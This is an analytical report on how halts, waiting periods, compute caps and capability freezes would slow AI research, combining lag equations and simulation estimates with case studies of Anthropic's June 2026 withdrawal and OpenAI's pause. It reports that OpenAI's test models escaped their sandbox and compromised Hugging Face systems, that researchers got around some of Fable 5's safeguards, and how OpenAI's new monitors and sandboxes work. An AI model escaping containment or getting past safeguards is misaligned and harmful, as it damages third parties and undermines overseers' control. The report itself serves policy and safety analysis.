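Recovery makes little difference to a short halt, reducing the loss over 30 days only from six days to about five. Over 180 days, it saves 15 to 21 days. The middle row seems the most realistic for a long halt, because extra copies and retries quickly stop helping. Even recovering half the shortfall in two months may be optimistic, since Anthropic's informal estimate implies closer to three months for a predecessor two months behind.

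The table compares research speed with speed on the day before the halt. Without the halt, researchers would have kept improving the stronger model too, often with the same methods. If half of the recovery in the middle row would have happened anyway, the halt sets research back by 10.5 days over 60 days and 28.5 over 180. An improvement reduces this loss only if it helps the fallback more than it would have helped the halted model. A persistent harness may be one such improvement, since weaker models gained most from it in *AutoLab*.

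If the order does not cover training, the developer can also finish a successor. Suppose the successor was 60 days away at the old speed. With the recovery in the middle row, finishing it would take about 70 days, or less if most of the remaining time is a training run that needs only chips. If the order then lets researchers use the successor, the slowdown ends when the successor is ready, about ten days later than originally expected.

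### Where extra effort stops helping

Retrying a task can make up for a weaker model's unreliability, but only if the model is able to solve the task at all. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models and found that newer ones solved more tasks that earlier ones could not, and were more consistent on tasks that earlier ones could already solve. The increase in newly solvable tasks was largest on FrontierMath and in cybersecurity and smallest on SWE-Bench Pro. The two oldest models also stopped benefiting from larger budgets sooner on FrontierMath. Retries should therefore recover much of what a halt takes away in ordinary programming, but much less on the hardest problems.

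Research decisions are especially hard to improve by giving a weaker model more tokens or running more copies of it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. Using roughly two to nine times as many tokens improved the results on school mathematics and simple coding. When the goal was competition mathematics, the agents kept refining their initial strategy, and the extra tokens produced "more refinement, not better decisions". *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that coding agents rarely give up a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug. Ten copies of one model may well start with the same wrong idea.

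Someone also has to choose among the attempts. The best selection method in *Before the Rollout Ends* closed only about half the gap between picking at random and always picking a correct attempt when there was one. If a researcher needs 15 minutes to check each of eight attempts, checking them all takes two hours, as long as some of the tasks would take by hand.

Researchers differ greatly in how many agents they can use. In mid-August, the top tenth of users at OpenAI each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over 11 times the median. By November, the highest figure was $23,000, according to Udinmwen. The typical researcher may therefore have room to run more agents, though heavy users may have work that is easier to delegate or check automatically.

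The compute available for experiments also limits recovery. A weaker model can make twenty attempts at a proof if the developer runs more copies of it, but testing twenty ideas for a better training method also requires twenty training runs. Chips freed by the halt can run some of these. Once those chips are in use, each extra attempt takes chips from another experiment, so a developer already short of compute will recover mostly through better tools and past work.

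## What simulations of automated research predict

A halt on one model ends when the order is lifted or a successor replaces the model. A deployment lag also applies to the successor and every later model. Under a lag, researchers always work with models somewhat behind the newest, so they take longer to build the next one. Most published estimates of how these delays add up come from one simulation, and several were made in response to Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research.

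### Why a lag delays later milestones by more than its own length

Let A(t) be the research productivity of the newest model at time t, and suppose that progress is proportional to the productivity of the models researchers use. If they use the newest one, A grows at a constant rate k:

dA/dt = k × A(t)

If they have to use models that are L months old, this becomes

dA/dt = k × A(t − L)

Growth is still exponential, but at a lower rate, λ. Substituting A = e^(λt) gives

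λ = k × e^(−λL)

A model L months old is e^(−λL) times as productive as the newest, so research that always lags by L months runs at that fraction of its full speed. The table gives the new doubling time for a slow and a fast case.

| Lag | If capability would double every 6 months | If it would double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 months | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
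| 3 months | 7.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 9 months | 10.7 months | 5.8 months |

In the slow case, a three-month lag first cuts research to 71% of its earlier speed, the same as a one-off halt with a three-month gap. Speed then recovers to 77%, because the old models are less far behind the new ones when progress is slower.

But the delay grows with every doubling. When the lag is short, each doubling takes longer by about 0.7 times the lag, so a milestone three doublings away is delayed by about twice the lag. A milestone less than about one and a half doublings away is delayed by less than the lag. With a three-month lag in the slow case, five doublings take 39 months instead of 30.

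Under a capability freeze, where researchers may never use anything better than today's model, productivity rises by the same amount each month instead of the same percentage. In the slow case, the first doubling takes 8.7 months, the second 17 and the third 35. A nine-month lag is stricter at first because it takes researchers back to older models, but the freeze soon becomes much stricter.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI research as a set of feedback loops and defines a loop's generation time as the time one cycle takes. For example, AI can help to train the next model or improve its own harness. A waiting period lengthens the training loop but not the harness loop, unless the rule treats a new harness as a new model. Developers would therefore have a reason to put more work into harnesses.

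The equation above assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, the corresponding equations without a lag can reach infinite capability on a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that in one such model any fixed deployment delay, however short, prevents this. Growth is still extraordinarily fast. Let r be the strength of the returns to research effort relative to the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. When r is above 1, the exponent of capability is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With r at 1.5 and a two-month delay, the exponent would grow elevenfold in a year. The proof does not cover systems with a second feedback loop that is not subject to the delay, as harness improvements might not be.

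### How the AI Futures Project simulates research

Most of the published estimates use a simulation maintained by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the simulation, people and AI write the code for experiments, and experiment compute limits how many they can run. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing what to study, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Experiments make AI software more efficient, though further improvements get harder to find. Better software and more training compute produce models with better coding ability and research taste, which speed up the next round of research.

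A simulation can represent the lag by basing the AI's contribution to coding and research taste on the newest model the rule permits. The company keeps its staff and chips and continues to train new models that its researchers cannot yet use.

The simulation tracks a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human researchers' taste and can fully automate AI research.
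- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The last two depend on a very rough translation from research ability to general ability. Only some of the simulation's parameters are based on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as intuitive guesses.

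One important guess is how quickly research taste improves. In the 2025 version with median parameters, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings got faster instead. The table of doubling times suggests that lags lengthen these fast takeoffs by the largest factor, though not necessarily by the most months. A nine-month lag adds 4.7 months to each doubling in the slow case and 3.8 in the fast one.

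The group has also changed how it estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive. It first extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the uplift (the speedup minus one) doubles at a steady rate.

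### The estimates for waiting periods

In December 2026 Lifland used the simulation to estimate what Amodei's proposal would do if it took effect in January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by a median of about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

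A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) presented results for superintelligence from the same simulation. Those results are in the last column of the table, beside Lifland's estimates for the earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

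The delays grow from one milestone to the next, as the lag equation predicts. SAR is delayed by about the length of the wait, and superintelligence by more than twice as much.

A longer wait also delays superintelligence less per day of waiting, by 2.1 days for the 60-day wait compared with 2.6 for the 14-day wait. The equation shows the same pattern, because a long lag slows progress so much that the older models are less far behind than they would otherwise have been.

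Gould and Bostock consider 126 days disappointing. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not provide that much time. They attribute this to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Fitting the lag equation to their two results implies that delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of roughly eight months. This extrapolates from only two points, but it suggests that a wait would have to be several times longer than 60 days.

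The gap can also be measured in research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), an article on a variant of the simulation, reports that taste in the AI Futures Project's version improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If progress is now 1.7 times as fast, a model 60 days old is about 0.8 standard deviations behind the newest. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be almost five behind, so "slightly behind" is a fair description only early in a takeoff.

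### Why the six-week training delay counts for so little

In the simulation, Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks is a much weaker measure than a 14-day wait, although it sounds stronger. Lifland therefore puts the resulting delay at only two or three days.

The main reason is that research continues with the existing models, and the delayed training run can use the results. The delay also happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. If the whole loss of two or three days occurred during the six weeks, research ran about 5–7% slower in that time than it would have with training on schedule. That is close to the loss estimated earlier for a two-point gap on Epoch's index.

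Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the simulation indicates, which may be partly because of how the simulation represents training. At least in its original form, it multiplies software efficiency by all the training compute accumulated so far, so a better algorithm immediately increases the value of training the company has already done. In reality, the company has to use more training compute before a model benefits from most such discoveries, and it uses less during the delay.

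The result still shows that delaying one model can achieve little if research continues. But the figure of two or three days does not apply to a halt, because a halt takes away a model that researchers already use.

### Compute caps compared with lags and freezes

A government could instead limit how much computing power a developer uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. It roughly estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

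That is almost three times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait, although the milestones are not quite the same. The cap is also a much larger intervention. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's present spending, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, so a 15% cap would remove more than three-quarters of that compute. The company would have less compute for experiments, research agents and training. Under a lag, it would keep that compute and lose only the advantage of new models over old ones.

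The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared minimum allocations of compute to customers and safety research with a rule that AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier. In the simulations, the nine-month lag allowed faster progress than the compute minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. Models trained nine months apart are fairly similar early in the takeoff but very different later, whereas the compute minimums take the same share of chips away from AI research throughout.

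A slowdown may be more valuable late in the takeoff. The AI Futures Project argues that moving too fast is riskier then, and that more capable AI can do more useful safety work in the time gained. But a government that wants to slow research this month would gain little from forcing a developer back to its earlier models, especially if the last few were close in capability.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Political feasibility aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more effect in the long run. They consider the options close enough that they would favour whichever was much easier to introduce. Their judgement covers policy as well as speed,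 so it does not imply that caps and lags or freezes cause equal delays.

### What the estimates take for granted

The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. At the recent pace of about 27 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by 4.4 points in 60 days. If a 60-day rule exempted any model less than five points above the last one to complete its wait, a developer that routinely put all its models through the wait could use its newest one immediately, and the rule would hardly slow it.

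annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would apply the wait to each checkpoint, a saved version of a model partway through training. That is closer to what the simulation assumes. But the proposal still covers a family of models only once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so its effect would depend on the meaning of "substantially".

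The estimates also assume that researchers obey the rule and cannot find a better model elsewhere. If a lag applied only to a developer's own models, its staff could use rivals' newer releases, though they would face the obstacles described earlier. A uniform rule, covering both internal use and outside release, would remove that option.

Even if the assumptions about the rule are right, the simulation may be wrong about research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for SAR in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July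 2027 to mid-2028, and all the authors now expect SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows research.

They explored several explanations for the simulation's error but reached no strong conclusion. An error in the forecast date may not affect the delay much, because the delay is the difference between two runs with the same parameters. An error in how much research speeds up with better models matters more. If the simulation still underestimates that effect, it also underestimates how much speed researchers lose when they have to use an older model.

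The median delays don't reflect the large uncertainty about the pace itself. In ronbodkin's variant, AI improves more slowly at judging whether success on a measurable test will carry over to real use, a kind of research judgement that is hard to supervise. AI's taste in this area improves by 0.5 standard deviations, instead of three, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. This change alone delays TED-AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is at least four times the delay that Lifland attributes to a 60-to-90-day wait.

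No independent model confirms these delays. Lifland ran the same simulation as Gould and Bostock, so their agreement shows mainly that they used it in similar ways. The one-year estimate for the compute cap comes from the group that built the simulation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a separate model of how to pace AI, but its figure of 1.5 years to get from an Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project.

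Other ways of modelling research can give very different answers. Whitfill and colleagues find that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. Their main model leaves out research labour, so a deployment lag would have no effect in it. That seems too extreme now that AI appears to be responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration. The disagreement is about how much research depends on better AI models, and rerunning the AI Futures Project's simulation cannot settle it.

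### A single halt in the same framework

The lag equation can also be adapted to a one-off halt. Suppose that for T days researchers may use nothing newer than a fallback model with a residual speed of r. Their productivity then rises in a straight line instead of exponentially, and the halt delays later milestones by

T − ln(1 + r × k × T) / k

where k is now the growth rate per day. The table compares this with the simpler estimate, T × (1 − r), for a fallback two months behind the halted model.

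| Length of halt | Normal doubling time | Delay from the simple ratio | Delay including slower model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 months | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2 months | 15 days | 16 days |
| 180 days | 6 months | 37 days | 66 days |
| 180 days | 2 months | 90 days | 118 days |

The simple ratio is accurate enough for a month, but over six months it leaves out much of the delay, because researchers would otherwise have moved on to better models several times.

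After the order lifts, growth returns to its old rate and every later milestone is late by the same number of days, whereas under a lag the delay builds up. The delay may shrink slightly because the developer kept buying chips and hiring people during the halt.

The longer delays in the table also require an order that keeps every newer model out of use, which an order naming a single model does not do. If capability normally doubles every six months and the developer can switch to an equally good or better successor after 60 days, the halt delays progress by about 16 days, even if the order stays in force for years. A standing lag of two months delays progress by about 38 days for every doubling.

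## What happened when leading models were withdrawn in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners, including some of Anthropic's staff, from using Anthropic's two newest models. In July and August OpenAI restricted its research after models it was testing broke into another company's systems. Neither company announced a figure for how much research slowed, but both episodes show what stopped, how quickly, and what researchers could still use.

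### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners, who use it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

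At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if both are in the United States. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco as well as its customers abroad.

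Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reports that they were offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Officials seem to have wanted this result. When Dario Amodei told Lutnick that the letter meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

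Anthropic's other models stayed available. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 began to fail, while new requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Customers could lose a job in progress, but they had a fallback model for the next one almost immediately.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the terms at any time, and that Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to both models the next day. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s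 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, so customers who write software still use the fallback model for a small part of their work.

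The fallback may also have had the ability that worried officials. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw Fable 5 had exploited. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, also thought the report should not have led to export controls. If they are right, the capability that prompted the order was still available in other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

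### Who at Anthropic lost access

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but it is unclear whether its American employees also stopped using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers in one place to disabling the models for all customers and in another to removing access for all users, which might include staff. Mowshowitz writes that an order covering only Fable 5 would have let work inside Anthropic continue. That suggests he thought the work had stopped, but he gives no source.

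American staff probably kept their access, or soon got it back. The letter did not require them to stop. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not check their nationality, but an employer can easily check the nationality of its staff. The letter of 26 June gave permission only to the foreign employees, presumably because their American colleagues had never needed it.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but gives no number. The number who lost access also depends on whether the restriction covered permanent residents. US export rules normally treat them as US persons, so the letter's term "foreign person" should exclude them, but Anthropic's statement refers to foreign nationals, which would include them.

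Foreign employees may have had a way around the order. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter covered the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. Perhaps an American researcher could have run a task on Mythos 5 and passed the result to a foreign colleague. But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic's lawyers may not have wanted to take the risk.

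Some researchers were also studying the halted model itself, and a fallback model is a much better substitute for a research tool than for the subject of the research. Someone testing whether a new safeguard works on Mythos 5 can use Opus 4.8 to write the code, but can't assume that results from testing the safeguard on Opus 4.8 would apply to Mythos 5. Outside testers had this problem too. According to Mowshowitz, the order shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's safeguards, and the US government refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

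### How much research Anthropic probably lost

The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, called the order plausibly, though accidentally, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to develop better AI. It was probably a very weak restriction on that use.

On Epoch's index, Fable 5 was between four and five points ahead of Opus 4.8. Under the earlier conversion from index points to research labour, researchers who switched to Opus 4.8 would have kept 82–88% of their speed. Foreign employees were without Mythos 5 for 14 days. If every researcher at Anthropic had been in that position, the company would have lost

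14 × (1 − 0.88) to 14 × (1 − 0.82) = 1.7 to 2.5 days

of progress. If half of them were (an assumed share), it would have lost about one day. Without any AI models, the same conversion implies a loss of seven or eight days for a company whose whole research staff was affected.

The loss could have been even smaller for researchers who went back to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the index, while Opus 4.8 scored about three points higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's version. If the two versions are comparable, Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, and these researchers would have lost almost nothing.

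Foreign employees' access to Mythos Preview depended on how Anthropic's lawyers read the letter. One passage names "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", while another refers more loosely to the Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic told customers that all its other models were unaffected. The letter did not mention any unreleased model that Anthropic's researchers may already have been using in June.

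These estimates leave out the work of getting the order lifted. Anthropic's staff reviewed Amazon's report, trained and tested the new classifier, and negotiated with officials. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and some of them presumably had to stay longer. Losing a week of research from a few dozen senior researchers could easily have slowed progress more than the switch to Opus 4.8 did.

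Nobody at Anthropic knew how long the order would last, which made it harder to decide how much effort to put into the fallback. Officials told Axios that the model had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Less than a week after the order, prediction markets cited by Mowshowitz put the chance of access returning at 30% by 26 June and 55% by 1 July. Adapting tools to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the halt will last six months, but the effort may be wasted if access returns before the work is finished.

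Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's releases whether it lost one or two days of progress. Its next Opus model came about two months after Opus 4.8, a normal interval for the company. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress also covers too many months to show a loss that small.

Albergotti suggests that if the government applied the same rule to every leading model, developing one might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on these models at all the major companies. Foreign researchers could not help train the next model, however good their fallback was. The loss would then depend on how many researchers a company had to exclude, not on the gap between the halted model and the fallback. The June order was too brief and too narrow to test this.

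### What customers used instead

Customers' behaviour is weak evidence about how valuable the halted model was, partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have moved much of their work to it by then, so most had little to move back. Those that had moved quickly were probably the most enthusiastic users, and they were also the most likely to complain.

The available accounts disagree. Belshaw, in *That escalated quickly*, had used Fable 5 a little and noticed hardly any difference between it and the Opus models, but followed people on Reddit for whom it had been "game changing". *The Once And Future Fable #2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Ball wrote that the government had made his world "dumber". Mowshowitz wrote, "I miss my Fable." Some of the disagreement may come from differences in their work, since someone who asks short questions would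 notice less than someone who gives the model jobs lasting several hours. None of them measured anything, and three days is too short to get past the excitement of a new model or to learn how to use it well.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The timing mattered more for security teams than for most users. Camille Stewart Gloster, a consultant whom Mowshowitz quotes, said companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers learned to use similar models. The companies could switch to Opus 4.8 for ordinary programming, but a delay in repairing vulnerabilities that only Mythos could find might leave them exposed.

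Weak evidence suggests that some customers turned to other suppliers. Open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's gateway rose between April and June. The withdrawal may have contributed, but so may the popularity of the new GLM 5.2, and comparing whole months cannot separate the two effects. According to Mowshowitz, the security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and setting up open-weight models. However, Stamos had written an open letter against the order, and a company can sign a backup contract without moving any work. The order may have better prepared companies for another halt without much changing which models they used during this one.

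Rival developers probably lost little, because Fable 5's limits on AI development work had already made it a poor research tool for them.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI developer had disclosed security incidents around that time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company restricted its research in response.

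OpenAI first paused certain uses of its leading models in its research computing clusters. The pause covered runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure way of executing code "fairly quickly", but gives no date. It then examined each remaining kind of job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes.

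This halt stopped leading models from running programs, so a researcher whose experiment needed code execution could not switch to another leading model. The only options were to use a weaker model, do without code execution or wait. Anthropic's foreign employees, by contrast, could give Opus 4.8 all the tools they had given Mythos 5.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. It does not say when the pause began, but it may have been around 20 July, when the service that its training runs shared was temporarily shut down. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns, and that the company denied that the new safeguards were a reaction to the Hugging Face breach alone.

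The other reason was Astra, which played no part in the breach. When OpenAI restricted the model on 7 August because of its possible hacking abilities, the company paused some internal work on Astra but continued testing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not moved many Astra workloads to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first, so research on making models more capable was probably delayed longest.

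Work that resumed had to meet new conditions:

- Programs written by a model, and other untrusted code, had to run in stronger sandboxes.
- Riskier workloads had less access to the internet and to OpenAI's other networks.
- Automated monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model of GPT-5.6 Sol's capability or higher used tools, and all use of Astra with tools.

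The monitoring can also cause small halts. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the research, safety and security teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### What the pause cost OpenAI

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give the length of the delays in days. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and tests.

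Other figures suggest that research as a whole did not slow for long. OpenAI's agents ran for far more hours in mid-August than before June, and experiments per researcher reached a record that month. If the pause had kept most researchers from using agents for several weeks, these figures should have fallen.

However, a small test and a huge training run each count as one experiment. A company that puts its largest run on hold and does smaller ones instead may complete more experiments while learning less from them. OpenAI's computing power was also growing, and Astra was probably making its researchers faster, so the number of experiments might have risen further without the pause. The record rules out a collapse in activity but not a substantial slowdown.

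Any delay to finished models was probably no more than a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra, though the original release date was unclear. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about a month after restricting it. By 8 September it was also using a stronger, next-generation model. The pause evidently had not stopped work on that model, though OpenAI may have done much of the training before July.

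The permanent safeguards may eventually delay research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves 1/1.2, or 83%, for the original work. If the monitors covered all of OpenAI's research agents but none of its experiments, and labour and experiment compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research would run at √0.83, or 91%, of its former speed. Over 180 days the company would lose about 16 days of progress, slightly more than if all research had stopped for two weeks.

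The true cost of monitoring is probably lower, because some agents use weaker models or no tools, and better monitors should need less computing power. It could be higher if monitoring also covered many of the experiments. Either way, an estimate that counts only the days of a pause can miss much of its effect, because the conditions for resuming work still apply after the pause ends. Anthropic's new classifier is a milder example of such a condition.

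OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including testing the barriers around other models. If a company that depends on its strongest model for this work could not use it at all, it would have trouble meeting the conditions for restoring access. By restricting Astra instead of banning it, OpenAI could let safety work with the model resume first.

Axios stresses that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped development. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It could therefore continue at full speed while OpenAI slowed, as OpenAI could when Anthropic slowed in June. The two episodes were more than a month apart, so the companies were never without their newest models at the same time.

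### Measuring the next halt

The table compares the three restrictions. June's order is the closest to a halt order because it was the only one that removed a finished model from people who already used it.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, after the breach | OpenAI, Astra from 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped in research | Foreign employees' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Leading models running code or using tools with internet access, and some reinforcement learning | Astra work outside more secure environments |
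| What continued | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | Limited code execution, then workloads approved one by one | Other models and approved Astra work |
| How long it lasted | 14 days for Mythos 5, 18 for Fable 5 | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, varying for other work | Many workloads still paused after 11 days |
| Cost figures the company announced | None | Monitoring overhead only | Monitoring overhead only |

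Anthropic may already have the records to measure how June's order affected its research. If its American researchers kept Mythos 5 while its foreign researchers lost it, the company could compare how much each group's output changed between early June and the two weeks of the order. It could count tasks completed, experiments started and how often people had to step in after an agent failed. A company-wide change, such as a holiday or a chip shortage, would affect both groups and so cancel out in the comparison.

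The comparison would need a fairly large staff. Suppose changes in individual researchers' output from one fortnight to the next have a standard deviation of 50%. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about 7 percentage points, so a slowdown of 12–18% would be only just distinguishable from chance. With 500 in each, the standard error would be about 3 points. The result would still understate the effect if foreign researchers' slower work also delayed their American colleagues, or if the Americans ran tasks for them.

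OpenAI could make a similar comparison because its workloads resumed at different times. But it let safety and alignment work resume first and probably left the hardest cases until last, so the teams that waited would differ from those that did not. Anthropic could run a cleaner test when its new 14-day wait for a model ends, by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a week before the rest.

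## What the order should name: a model, a family, an age or a capability level

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 named two models. An order could instead name every model one developer has built, every model below a certain age, or every model above a certain capability level. Each choice would leave researchers with a different fallback model.

Suppose a developer's strongest model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI. A rival's paid service would make it 2.8 times as fast, the developer's previous model 2.2 times and an open-weight model 1.9 times. The rival finished training its model two months ago, the previous model is six months old, and the open-weight model is one month old.

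| What the order bars from AI research | Best model left | Residual speed | Retained uplift | Cost of a 30-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest model | Rival's service (2.8) | 93% | 90% | 2 days |
| Every model the developer has made | Rival's service (2.8) | 93% | 90% | 2 days |
| Every model under three months old, whoever made it | Predecessor (2.2) | 73% | 60% | 8 days |
| Every model with a multiplier above 2.5, whoever made it | Predecessor (2.2) | 73% | 60% | 8 days |
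| Every model with a multiplier above 2, whoever made it | Open-weight model (1.9) | 63% | 45% | 11 days |
| Every AI model | None | 33% | 0% | 20 days |

In this case, naming the developer's whole family slows research no more than naming one model, because researchers turn to the rival either way. In practice, though, the rival's contract terms and classifiers would keep them from using its service for everything. If the service could do half the work and researchers did the rest with the best other model they had, research would keep 82% of its speed under an order naming one model and 75% under an order naming the family. If the rival refused to sell at all, it would keep 73% and 63%. Naming the family therefore adds most when rivals are unwilling to sell.

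Lowering a capability limit has an effect only when it rules out another model. In this example, lowering it from 2.7 to 2.3 changes nothing because no model lies between those levels. Lowering it from 2.3 to 2.1 rules out the predecessor, and research loses another three days of progress a month. Whoever sets the limit needs to know which models are just below it.

### Waiting periods and age limits

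Amodei would temporarily restrict models that are significantly more capable. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, though in a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei would let a qualified agency make it much longer. During the wait, nobody could use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, but staff could presumably use it for safety research. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day trial partly as practice.

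Amodei wants to separate the ordinary help models have given for years, such as speeding up calculations on chips, from a future in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. A waiting period does this only indirectly, because researchers may hand over as much work as they like to a model once it is old enough.

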